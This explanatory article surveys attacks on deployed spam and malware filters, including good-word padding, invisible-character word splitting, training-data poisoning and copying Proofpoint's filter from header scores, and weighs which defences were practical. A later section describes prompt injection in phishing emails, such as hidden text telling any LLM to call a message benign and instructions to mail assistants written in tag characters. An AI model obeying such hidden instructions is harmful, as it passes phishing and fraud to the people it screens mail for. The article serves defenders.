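# Attacks on machine learning systems in use: what has been attacked and how it could have been avoided

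## What is an attack on a machine learning system, and what does an attacker need?

A machine learning system is software that makes decisions using patterns extracted from examples, rather than rules written by a programmer. Mail providers use such systems to catch spam, shops to rank products, and banks to check faces. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system misjudge something, or to extract something its owner keeps private. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable.

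### How a mail filter learns

SpamBayes, a free spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues examined in 2008, works by scoring words. Its training data is a collection of old emails, each with a label: spam or legitimate. For every word *w* the training program takes the share of spam emails that contain it, S(*w*), and the share of legitimate emails that contain it, L(*w*), and computes

score(*w*) = S(*w*) / (S(*w*) + L(*w*)).

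Suppose "invoice" occurs in 1% of the spam and 9% of the legitimate mail. Its score is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. A word that occurs in only one or two emails is weak evidence, so the program shifts its score towards a neutral value. The shift is smaller for words that occur in more emails. The model is the resulting list of words and their scores.

When a new message arrives, the filter looks up the scores of its words, combines the most informative ones into a single number and compares that number with two thresholds. It then labels the message legitimate, spam or "unsure". Because both spam and ordinary mail change over time, an organisation would retrain the filter regularly, perhaps weekly. Most modern models use a neural network, which may hold millions of numbers, instead of a word list, but they still have separate training and deployment stages.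 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses these two stages as the basis for its account of attacks.

### The system around the model

A mail filter needs more than a list of word scores. It needs software to fetch each message, strip its formatting and split it into words, and a rule for handling messages with high scores. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) complain in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on attacks tends to overlook this. The model is one component of a machine learning system, and some inputs never reach it.

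The same paper describes Facebook's defences against spam, where a spammer has to get past several layers besides the models that examine a post's content. One layer looks for automated activity, another checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and a third compares the account's behaviour, such as how fast it acts, with that of ordinary users. The content models come last, and a separate stage then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA, or wait.

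Adding components to a system can also give attackers more ways in. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Gmail's attachment scanning. Gmail first runs quick checks for known malicious files. A model called Magika then identifies each file's type from 1,536 of its bytes, and the system uses the result to pick a specialised scanner, one for PDF documents or one for Windows programs. Magika does not detect malware itself, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner built for a different kind of threat, and the attacker never has to fool the PDF scanner.

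### Evasion, poisoning and model copying

Evasion means changing an input so that a model already trained and in use gets it wrong. A spammer can evade a filter by misspelling the words that mark a message as spam, or by adding words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker who has the model's internals can use a program that calculates which small change to the input would shift the model's output most, makes that change, and repeats until the model's answer changes. An input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, usually by an optimisation algorithm, is called an adversarial example.

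Poisoning means feeding a system training data intended to make it misjudge later inputs. In the "invoice" example, suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. The attacker sends 100 more spam emails, all containing "invoice", and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam emails, or 10%, and its score rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. This makes real invoices more likely to be marked as spam, even though nobody has altered the software. Nelson and colleagues used the same method with far more words to make SpamBayes useless in an experiment.

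Model copying means training a substitute for someone else's model from its outputs. For example, an attacker sends many messages to a filter, records how it classifies each one, and trains a private filter on the messages and their classifications. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction and consider an exact copy unattainable, though a substitute may perform about as well at the task. Attackers often copy a model to prepare for evasion, because they can test wordings on the substitute without the original's owner noticing.

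Authors use "evasion" in different senses. Apruzzese and colleagues would reserve it for the attacker's goal of getting past a detector, by any means. That is reasonable, because many attackers who poison training data ultimately want to do this. But the narrower sense is more useful for choosing defences, because protecting the training data does not stop an attacker from misspelling a word to get past a detector.

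### Three questions for sorting attacks

Nelson and colleagues sort attacks by three questions, which their group had set out in an earlier paper.

- Does the attacker influence the training data? If so the attack is "causative"; if the attacker only sends inputs to a finished model and watches the results, it is "exploratory".
- Does the attack let bad inputs through, or block good ones? They call the former an integrity violation and the latter an availability violation.
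- Is it aimed at one target or at everything? A "targeted" attack affects one kind of message, an "indiscriminate" one a broad class.

In principle, any combination of these answers is possible. A contractor who poisons a client's mail filter so that it blocks rivals' bids mounts a causative, availability, targeted attack. A spammer who disguises bulk advertising mounts an exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate one. Some combinations are difficult to carry out against a mail filter. To block a good message without touching the training data, the attacker would have to alter a message that another person writes.

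The question about blocking and letting through also leaves out model copying, which does neither. Biggio and Roli and the NIST taxonomy both add another category, privacy violations, which covers extracting information about the model or its training data.

### Four conditions for a feasible attack

To attack a system in use, an attacker needs control of an input, some feedback on the result, and a payoff that outweighs the effort and expense. For poisoning, the attacker also needs a way to influence the training data. Removing any one of these stops the attack, but in practice defenders can often remove only part of one.

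**Control over an input.** Anyone who can send email has some control over an input, but that control is seldom complete. The altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose: spam must be readable, and a malicious PDF must open on the victim's computer. Simple rules can limit the attacker further. Gmail refuses an attachment whose name ends in ".exe" before it uses Magika, so rearranging the file's bytes doesn't help. Files ending in ".pdf" appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner, and Nasr and colleagues had to remove the ending before their attack could work. A rule like the ".exe" ban also blocks people who have an honest reason to mail a program.

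Attackers need feedback to find out what works. A spammer, for example, can open an account with the same provider and see where a test message lands. Even in attacks that researchers sometimes describe as having zero knowledge of the model, the attacker knows what task the model performs and roughly which features of the input matter, and relies on the labels or scores that the model returns. Biggio and Roli therefore doubt that the phrase is apt. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

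Facebook's funnel gives attackers less of this feedback. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, the same post may get different responses at different times, and the check for automation stops rapid repeated attempts. A well-funded attacker can still work around limits on queries.

Having a copy of the model can substitute for feedback. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the published version, so the researchers could work out their changes in private. To test how much secrecy would help, they attacked a version retrained from a different random starting point. With ten bytes changed, the success rate fell from about 90% to 35%. It rose again when they trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once.

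An attacker may need a way to add to the training data. If an organisation retrains its spam filter on all incoming mail, anyone who can send it an email can do this. Careful labelling does not prevent it, because the attack messages really are spam. Freezing the model would, but the filter would then fall behind as spam changes. Nelson and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to test each message before learning from it and discard it if a filter trained with it does markedly worse on known mail than one trained without it. In a small trial, this caught every message meant to wreck the filter in general, but it failed against messages aimed at one future email, because their effect does not show up on past mail.

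Such a route is hard to find except in systems that keep learning from the public. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world for this reason, and the real cases they list all involve systems that operators kept updating with newly received data.

**An attacker needs a payoff that justifies the effort.** Apruzzese and colleagues note that any attacker can succeed with enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to make success take more effort than it is worth. Counting queries alone can give a misleading measure of that effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant needed 608. But the winners were two people who finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12, so the third-placed solution might well have been less work for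 a criminal.

The defence Google later put into Gmail works on this condition. Before it, changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. Afterwards, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded in only 20%. Changing 50 bytes is hardly more trouble than changing 13, so the attack is harder because more attempts fail. How much a failed attempt matters depends on the rest of the system. An attacker who can retry freely may accept one success in five, but may give up if each failure means losing an account.

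### Grades of evidence

Reports of attacks differ greatly in what they establish. A malicious incident is an attack on a system in use, for gain or to cause harm. A live test is an attack by researchers on a product in use, without intent to harm. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model, or a copy of one, that they run themselves.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, has adopted a similar scale for ATLAS, its public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these labels. MITRE's scale differs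 from the three terms above in that a "realistic" system need not be one that anybody uses, and in that MITRE grades techniques rather than single cases. The second difference matters when a label covers a broad heading. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), for example, acquiring public AI materials counts as Realized, while the narrower entry for acquiring datasets is only Demonstrated.

A successful attack in the laboratory does not show that anyone has attacked a deployed system, or even that the attack would work on one. The researchers choose the model, know how it works, feed it inputs directly and face no other defences. They also do not need the attack to make a profit. Most of the literature uses such set-ups. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems.

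The Gmail study includes a laboratory demonstration and a live test, and the attacker needed more for the live test. On Magika alone, changing five bytes caused an error in 90% of cases when the researchers were free to damage the files. Keeping the files valid raised the number to 13 bytes. To get a file through Gmail, Nasr and colleagues also had to pick a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not yet recognise, defeat the older file-type checks and remove the ".pdf" ending. The message reached a second account of their own, and the file still opened on a computer running Ubuntu. They had Google's permission and sent malware to nobody else. The 90% figure covers only Magika's errors, and the live test was a proof of concept with a single PDF. Neither was a malicious incident. Incident databases hold few reports of attacks built on adversarial examples, though victims may not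 notice an attack or may keep quiet about it.

### When an attack could have been avoided

An attack could have been avoided if some measure would have removed a step the attack depended on, and if that measure was known and practical at the time. A measure is practical if its burden is small relative to the damage the defender had reason to expect. That burden includes upkeep, computing, and harm to ordinary users, such as legitimate mail that ends up in the spam folder.

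If the weakness in Gmail had led to a real attack, whether Google could have avoided it would have depended on the defence. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment was an obvious option and would have made Magika's mistakes harmless, but Nasr and colleagues describe scanning on that scale as too slow and expensive to be practical. The defence now in place is affordable but would not have been available in time, because it came out of the study that exposed the problem. Google could, however, have published one version of Magika and run another, separately trained. That idea was familiar and would have required little more than a second training run. It would have denied the attacker an exact copy of the model and made the attack much less successful, although an attacker prepared to train several substitutes could have recovered a good part of the lost success.

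## How do spammers hide a message's content from a filter?

A spammer has to show the recipient an advertisement or a fake invoice without the filter recognising it. One way is to leave the words typical of spam in place and surround them with words typical of legitimate email. This works against a filter that adds up the evidence from individual words, because the legitimate words offset the suspicious ones.

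### How SpamBayes scores a whole message

SpamBayes starts from the word score given earlier. A word that has appeared in one spam email and nowhere else would score exactly 1. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, reminded his fellow SpamBayes developers why that is unacceptable: a single 1 or 0 would fix the verdict on a message, whatever its other words were. The program therefore averages the score with a neutral 0.5. The neutral value has a weight of 0.45, and the score has a weight of *N*(*w*), the number of training emails that contain the word:

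f(*w*) = (0.45 × 0.5 + *N*(*w*) × score(*w*)) / (0.45 + *N*(*w*)).

The score of the word that appeared in a single spam email drops from 1 to about 0.84. The score of "invoice", which appeared in 100 of the 2,000 training emails in the earlier example, rises only from 0.1 to 0.102.

To judge a message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its words, those with values furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word between 0.4 and 0.6. Nelson and colleagues set out how it combines them, using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests. Suppose the message has *n* such words. Let *P* be the product of all their values f(*w*), and let *Q* be the product of all the values 1 − f(*w*). For *P* the program computes

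t(*P*) = *P* × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n*−1)!), where *a* = −ln *P*,

and it does the same for *Q*. The result is the probability that *n* numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have a product no larger than the one observed. The message score is then

(1 + t(*P*) − t(*Q*)) / 2.

In ordinary spam the values f(*w*) are close to 1. This makes *Q* far smaller than chance would produce, so t(*Q*) is near 0, t(*P*) is near 1, and the message scores close to 1. For legitimate mail these values are reversed, and the score is close to 0. If a message contains strong evidence of both spam and legitimate mail, t(*P*) and t(*Q*) are both small and the score is near 0.5. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* describes such a message as one that looks very much like both kinds of mail. The default thresholds are 0.15 for legitimate mail and 0.9 for spam.

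Suppose a spam email contains four words that suggest spam, each with a value of 0.95. The spammer keeps those words and adds others that, like "invoice", have a value of 0.1.

| Innocent words added | t(*P*) | t(*Q*) | Message score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.999 | spam |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.60 | unsure |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.74 | 0.13 | legitimate |

The four spam words are still there with the same values, but the other words now outweigh them. Twelve words fit in a single sentence, but they have to be words that the program scores as signs of legitimate mail, since it would have ignored neutral ones.

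### Good words

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Researchers worked out the details in laboratory demonstrations in 2004 and 2005.

Adding random words to spam mostly fails to get it past a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls a test in which only 0.04% of such messages got through the POPFile filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them.

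Adding common English words to a message works better. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded a very short advertisement for a spyware remover with such words, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. With 50 words, the free filter SpamBayes labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions "unsure". With 100 it labelled 943 legitimate, and with 200 all of them. CRM114, another free filter, caught every version. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had almost no header information (sender, route, date), which most such filters rely on heavily. Real spam would therefore probably need more added words.

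Lowd and Meek had better data, half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Without any contact with the filters, they chose words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam. They needed to add 112 of these words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, which, like SpamBayes, treats each word as separate evidence. They needed 149 for a maximum entropy filter, which fits the weights of all words together.

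A spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words, 29 and 9 respectively, but had to send more than 60,000 tests to find them. A search that took only 3,000 to 4,000 tests ended with 59 and 20 words. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 tests would be reasonable for reaching ten million inboxes, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

Defenders can cut off one source of feedback by blocking remote images, which the recipient's mail program fetches from the spammer's server, revealing that the message arrived. This takes little effort, but it does nothing against the 112-word attack, which needs no feedback. The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Their strongest attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the other filter. After retraining on messages that contained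 the added words, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. The test favoured the defenders, because the retrained filters faced the same word lists again. A spammer with a new list would have the advantage until the next retraining. Retraining also needs a steady supply of freshly labelled mail, which spammers can try to poison.

The same weakness has been found outside email. In July 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber published a live test of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to recognise malware. They appended certain strings of text to malicious programs, without rewriting the programs themselves, so that the model would classify them as harmless. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported that this worked on about 85% of the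 files they tried, and Cylance measured 50% in its own tests.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that the bypass was universal and pointed out that the product had other protections. The company added a check for tampering when the software extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had these changes in place for cloud-based scoring three days after the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected them to stop attacks using the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar tricks, and advised using other kinds of detection alongside the model.

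### Text that the recipient never sees

A hundred stray words at the foot of a bank notice look odd, so the spammers in the malicious incidents below hid the padding from recipients. They could do this because an email has two forms. The source is the text that travels between mail servers, usually written in HTML, the language of web pages. The rendered page is what the recipient's mail program displays from that source. A filter that takes its words from the source also picks up words that the mail program never displays.

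*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes an early attack on Gmail, some years before the paper. A spammer noticed that when the same attachment part occurred several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible part with the names of many reputable web domains, hoping they would count in the message's favour. Bursztein does not report how much spam got through this way. Google ran both the filter and the display, so it could easily have left the undisplayed part out of the score. But some people read their Gmail in other programs, which may display a different part. Scoring each part separately and acting on the worst result would have protected them too, though it would have taken some extra computing.

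Most hidden text relies on style rules, the instructions in an HTML email that set fonts, colours and sizes. A rule can shrink text to nothing, match its colour to the background, or stop the mail program from displaying it. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, tracked this practice from March 2024 to July 2025. One fake PayPal message contained a cheerful line about an order in letters one pixel high. In a fake Wells Fargo message, the attackers inserted hidden characters inside words a filter might look for.

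Another of the group's examples is an English-language email that posed as the American tool retailer Harbor Freight. Hidden French words in the email misled the language detection in Microsoft's mail filter. A filter that chooses its rules by language would then apply the wrong ones. The attack on Gmail's Magika model exploited the same kind of weakness.

For *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues inspected 386 phishing emails that people had reported to Signal Spam, a French organisation, in 2024. About 15% contained hidden readable text, such as news articles or passages from Wikipedia, and about 15% contained long hidden strings of random characters. In 21%, the senders had put harmless text in the plain-text version of the message and the lure only in the HTML version. In 47%, the lure was inside a picture, where a filter that only processes text finds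 almost nothing. These shares overlap because many emails used several methods. They may also differ from the shares in all phishing mail, because the sample included only emails that users had noticed and reported.

### Words split by invisible characters

Besides diluting suspicious words with padding, a spammer can break them up so that the filter no longer finds them. Spammers have long done this by inserting spaces, punctuation and zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. In 2026 one group did it on a very large scale with a new set of characters.

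Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. They were intended to mark the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete, and most programs do not show them. An attacker can therefore write a whole hidden message in tag characters, and the block became well known in 2025 through research on prompt injection (placing text in content that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction). Microsoft built a rule to detect such messages in email. The rule instead caught a phishing campaign offering business loans, whose senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding".

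The recipient still sees "funding", but a rule that searches for those seven letters in a row finds "fun", an unknown character and "ding". A machine learning model may be misled in the same way, because it first cuts text into familiar pieces, and what it has learned about "funding" does not carry over to the fragments. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a laboratory demonstration on text messages, reports that three conventional types of model fell below 20% accuracy when the researchers altered the characters, visibly or invisibly. BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, kept between 94% and 97% accuracy when they added spaces, inserted characters or substituted similar-looking ones.

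Microsoft's rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The senders almost stopped at weekends. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February, fell by about 80% by late March, and dropped sharply after 15 May. On the first day the messages came from 148 domains whose names combined words from a small set, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding".

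The tag characters may have achieved very little. Microsoft reports that detection layers that did not depend on them, such as sender and link reputation and models for spam and phishing, flagged over 99% of the messages. On the peak day, the rest would have been fewer than 24,000 messages, some of which the rule for tag characters may have caught. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and it does not cover other providers, whose filters may have done worse. The spammers used the characters for three months, so they presumably expected some benefit, but the campaign began before they adopted them and continued after they dropped them.

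### Filters that use language models

Some newer filters ask a large language model what the sender of a message wants. The model handles misspellings and odd phrasing better than a word list does, but it still depends on the text it receives.

Cisco Talos showed that hidden text can change how a language model interprets a phishing email. The researchers used a real email that posed as a notice about an expiring Outlook password. When they gave its full HTML source to GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, the model judged the intent "neutral". After they added a short piece of hidden text, it judged the intent "positive". In a second test, hidden text led the model to classify the message as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting action. These were laboratory tests with a single email and a small model, and the researchers did not try to remove the hidden text before giving the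 model the email.

Spammers have adopted a longer version of the same method, using whole paragraphs instead of single words. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two samples in May 2026. One was a fake warning about cloud storage that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in font size zero. The other used health insurance as its lure and contained a calm office conversation copied from a romance novel, in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott classify both as prompt injection, but neither text contains an instruction, so the method is closer to the good word attack. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a spammer could disguise a list of good words by finding paragraphs that contain many of them.

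Hidden instructions are rarer. On 6 September 2025 someone sent a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden text telling any "LLM" to classify the email as benign and low risk. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes the case, citing the security firm StrongestLayer. The email also contained hidden remarks in several languages, perhaps to confuse language detection.

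*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate campaign. The attackers sent phishing emails from hijacked business accounts and placed a block of small grey text far below the lure. The text imitated data about the recipient's open browser tabs, then continued in the first person, as if an AI system were explaining what it was looking at. The attackers apparently wanted a scanning model to mistake the block for its own context and overlook the lure.

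Bertiger and Wescott, researchers at Sublime Security, estimate that the kind of injection that makes headlines, with open commands to the model, is under 1% of what they see. Their colleagues Scholten and Filar write that hidden benign text accounts for almost all the injection they see. Neither pair gives the share of all email that contains either kind. Wescott told IT Brew about "a few dozen" unique cases of hidden benign text in one week, and said of the method, "We did not see it work."

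Sublime sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in showing that they exist and that its product stops them. Its samples are also all messages that it detected, and it might never have known about a message that succeeded completely. The evidence shows that criminals are trying these methods, but not how often they succeed.

By the autumn of 2026, some attackers were targeting the assistants that summarise people's mail rather than the filter. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which hidden text could make the assistant present an email as legitimate or urgent if the recipient had overlooked it. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud of 22 October, for about $88,000, in which the attackers wrote an instruction to mail-reading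 assistants entirely in tag characters. The research that made these characters known had also used them to carry hidden messages.

### Giving the filter what the recipient sees

All the hiding methods rely on a difference between the message's source and the rendered page, so the direct remedy is to remove that difference before the filter classifies the message.

The easiest step is normalisation, which means converting text to a standard form before a model or a rule processes it. Software deletes the invisible characters, which restores split words such as "funding". ActiveCampaign, the email marketing service through which most of the 2026 campaign passed, told Microsoft that its checks gave messages the same verdict with and without such characters. If so, the trick had no effect on those checks. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses: the flag emoji of England, Scotland and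 Wales include tag characters, and Persian spelling requires a zero-width character inside many words. The filter should therefore normalise a copy and deliver the original unchanged. For tag characters, this takes a few lines of code. Operators of vulnerable filters could easily have blocked the 2026 method, because defenders had known about word-splitting for years and about the block of tag characters since 2025 at the latest.

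The Adidas newsletter consists of ordinary letters, so deleting invisible characters does not remove it. The filter has to work out which text the style rules hide. Cisco Talos recommends removing such text before the message reaches any detection model, which also keeps hidden instructions away from a language model or an assistant. This takes more work than normalisation, because text can be hidden by its size, colour or transparency, or by a container too small to show it. A rule that matches only text in the exact background colour would have missed the romance novel, whose colour was slightly different. Developers have to keep adding rules, and a mistake could delete text that the recipient does see.

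A filter that analyses the rendered image of a message does not need a list of every hiding method. It draws the message as a mail program would, then uses optical character recognition to extract the visible text. Microsoft's filter can do this. The method deals with split words and hidden paragraphs. It also deals with lures inside pictures, which Dalmiere and colleagues found in almost half of their sample and which no processing of the source text would reveal.

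The main drawback of rendering messages and recognising the text in the image is the computing it takes at the scale of a mail provider. Blurred or distorted lettering can also defeat the recognition. A provider could reduce the computing by rendering only messages that contain hidden text or come from unfamiliar senders. Even perfect recognition would leave gaps. The grey block in Scholten and Filar's sample was small and far down the page, but the mail program did display it, so rendering would not exclude it from what the filter reads. The campaign that Barracuda analysed put its harmful content in a password-protected attachment and the password in the message, so nothing on the page itself needed to look dangerous. For assistants that act on mail, Barracuda also recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. This causes delay, but it still works when the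 hidden instruction has got through.

### Concealment and reputation as evidence

A filter that removes hidden text can first record that it was there. Honest senders have little reason to put an invisible character in the middle of "funding", so finding one is evidence against the message. When Dalmiere and colleagues ran their sample through SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, emails with deliberately broken HTML tended to get higher spam scores, which gives some support to this idea.

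Such evidence is weaker when harmless mail uses the same technique. The first version of Microsoft's rule matched every message containing a tag character, including those with the three flags. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding test messages. Once the campaign began, its domains accounted for about 96% of the matches. Blocking on this signal alone would therefore have stopped mainly harmless mail before 9 February and mainly phishing afterwards.

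Text hidden by style rules is harder to use as evidence, because legitimate senders often hide content too. A newsletter may contain one layout for phones and another for computers and display only one. Marketing mail often includes an invisible image that records when someone opens the message. Cisco Talos found concealment much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but a filter that rejected every message with hidden content would block many newsletters. Hidden text unrelated to the visible message is a better sign of spam, though the filter has to compare the two.

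The sender's reputation does not depend on the message's wording, and it contributed to Microsoft's 99%. New domains with no history of normal mail are suspicious even if their text looks innocent. The 2026 campaign partly avoided this problem by sending through ActiveCampaign, whose servers have a good reputation because many ordinary businesses use them. About 92% of the mail came from a single block of internet addresses, but an email provider that blocked those addresses would also have blocked mail from those businesses. ActiveCampaign was better placed to act because it could examine new accounts before they sent in bulk, though honest customers would also have faced more checks.

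Hijacked accounts and trusted domains cause the same difficulty. The email that Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation checks. In Scholten and Filar's case, the senders were real businesses that had never written to the targeted company before. Sublime's system counted that against them. A check for first contact is easy to run because the provider already has the records. It also counts against every genuine new customer or supplier, so a filter can use it to support other evidence but can seldom reject a message on that basis alone.

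## How have attackers copied or retrained a spam filter?

Hiding text changes only the message, so the spammer still has to find out what the filter lets through. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, finding the shortest lists of good words took thousands of test messages. A spammer who copies the filter can run such tests in private. A spammer can also change the filter itself by poisoning its training data.

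### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

Mail filters often record their findings in a message's header, where other software at the receiving organisation can use them. Proofpoint, an American email security company, put several numerical scores there. In 2019 Nick Landers and Will Pearce, of the consultancy Silent Break Security, used these scores in a live test to copy part of Proofpoint's filter. They presented the work in *42* (2019), a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September. Their code, described in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), collects scored emails and uses them to build a "copy-cat model".

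A sender does not normally see the header lines that a recipient's filter adds to a message, but bounced mail can reveal them. When someone writes to an address that does not exist, the filter may score the message and pass it to the organisation's mail server, which finds no such recipient and returns the message with those lines still in it. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists such bounces among the conditions for the attack.

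MITRE ATLAS records the other steps. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. After comparing the scores, they chose one, "mlxlogscore", which generally lay between 1 and 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They searched this substitute model for words that changed the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" were among those that lowered it. Finally, they used these findings to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

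A filter's scores are far more useful for copying it than its verdicts. If a spammer changes one word and the filter blocks both versions, the spammer can't tell from the verdicts whether the change helped. But if the score rises from 310 to 340, and a higher score means the message looks less like spam, the spammer knows that the change helped and by how much.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this flaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities, dates from 30 March 2020 and lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint also considered the danger small. It replied that the copied score was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. The vast majority of customers also ran a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of mail would not match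 it. Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes, and customers who had switched on a feature called recipient verification would not have produced the bounces.

These points limit the damage, but they do not show that the attack failed. Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product. Attackers can still benefit from improving an interim score if it feeds into the verdict, and customers without the second engine had less protection. MITRE ATLAS concludes that the researchers bypassed the filter, whereas the CVE entry mentions only better scores and the goal of delivering malicious email. Neither source includes a count of the messages that reached an inbox because of the copy, so its practical value remains uncertain.

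### Withholding the scores

The risk was known long before 2019. *The War Against Spam* (2007), by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, discussed two features that users would welcome but spammers could exploit: a spam folder sorted by score and a spam score in each message's header. Spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived, and with either feature they could also have learned how close a blocked message had come to getting through.

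*Automated enumeration of email filtering solutions* (Williams, 2014) showed that bounced mail was already leaking spam scores, including one in a Proofpoint header. Williams, who worked for the security firm NCC Group, found that 42% of the 500 largest US companies accepted mail for non-existent recipients and that 31% sent automated replies. Williams also found that business-like wording, legal disclaimers and attached office documents lowered spam scores significantly, but did not copy a model.

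Williams recommended refusing mail for unknown recipients at the first server it reaches, before any filter scores it. Proofpoint's recipient verification does this. The organisation has to keep an accurate list of its addresses at that server and share the list with any outside company that runs the filter. It also has to limit wrong guesses, since refusals would otherwise help an attacker work out which addresses exist. Honest senders who mistype an address still get a notice from their own mail server.

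Customers could also stop Proofpoint from adding the header. According to the company, this did not affect the filter's performance, though some customers used the scores in other software. Rounding the scores would be a compromise, and lower precision is one of the measures MITRE ATLAS suggests.

Either measure would have removed the step this attack depended on, at little expense, and the reasons for taking them had been public for years. Proofpoint left both to its customers' settings. An attacker can still copy a filter that hides its scores by training a substitute on its verdicts alone, but this takes more messages, which gives the defender more chances to notice them.

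### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Taylor and colleagues wrote that Gmail's sender reputations and learned rules relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". A spammer who controls Gmail accounts can therefore send spam to them and click "Not Spam". If the filter learns from enough of these reports, similar spam will reach other people.

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Google's spam filter, according to Bursztein, who worked on the company's defences against abuse. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts, which used "massive amounts" of false reports. These incidents show that attackers have tried to poison spam filters outside the laboratory. But Bursztein does not disclose how many reports or accounts the spammers used, how Google noticed them, or whether any attempt let more spam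 through. Google may have noticed an attempt only after it had begun to work. The spammers kept trying, which suggests that they expected some success or that trying took little effort.

Taylor and colleagues complained that many users hardly ever looked in their spam folders, so genuine corrections were scarce. False corrections can then make up a large share of the total, even if they are rare compared with all mail. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's accuracy.

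Bursztein's first defence is to limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. Suppose 200 accounts each send 5,000 false reports, a million in all. If the filter learns from at most 20 reports per account, only 4,000 of them count, and the spammer would need 50,000 accounts to make a million count. A less strict version gives less weight to each further report from the same account.

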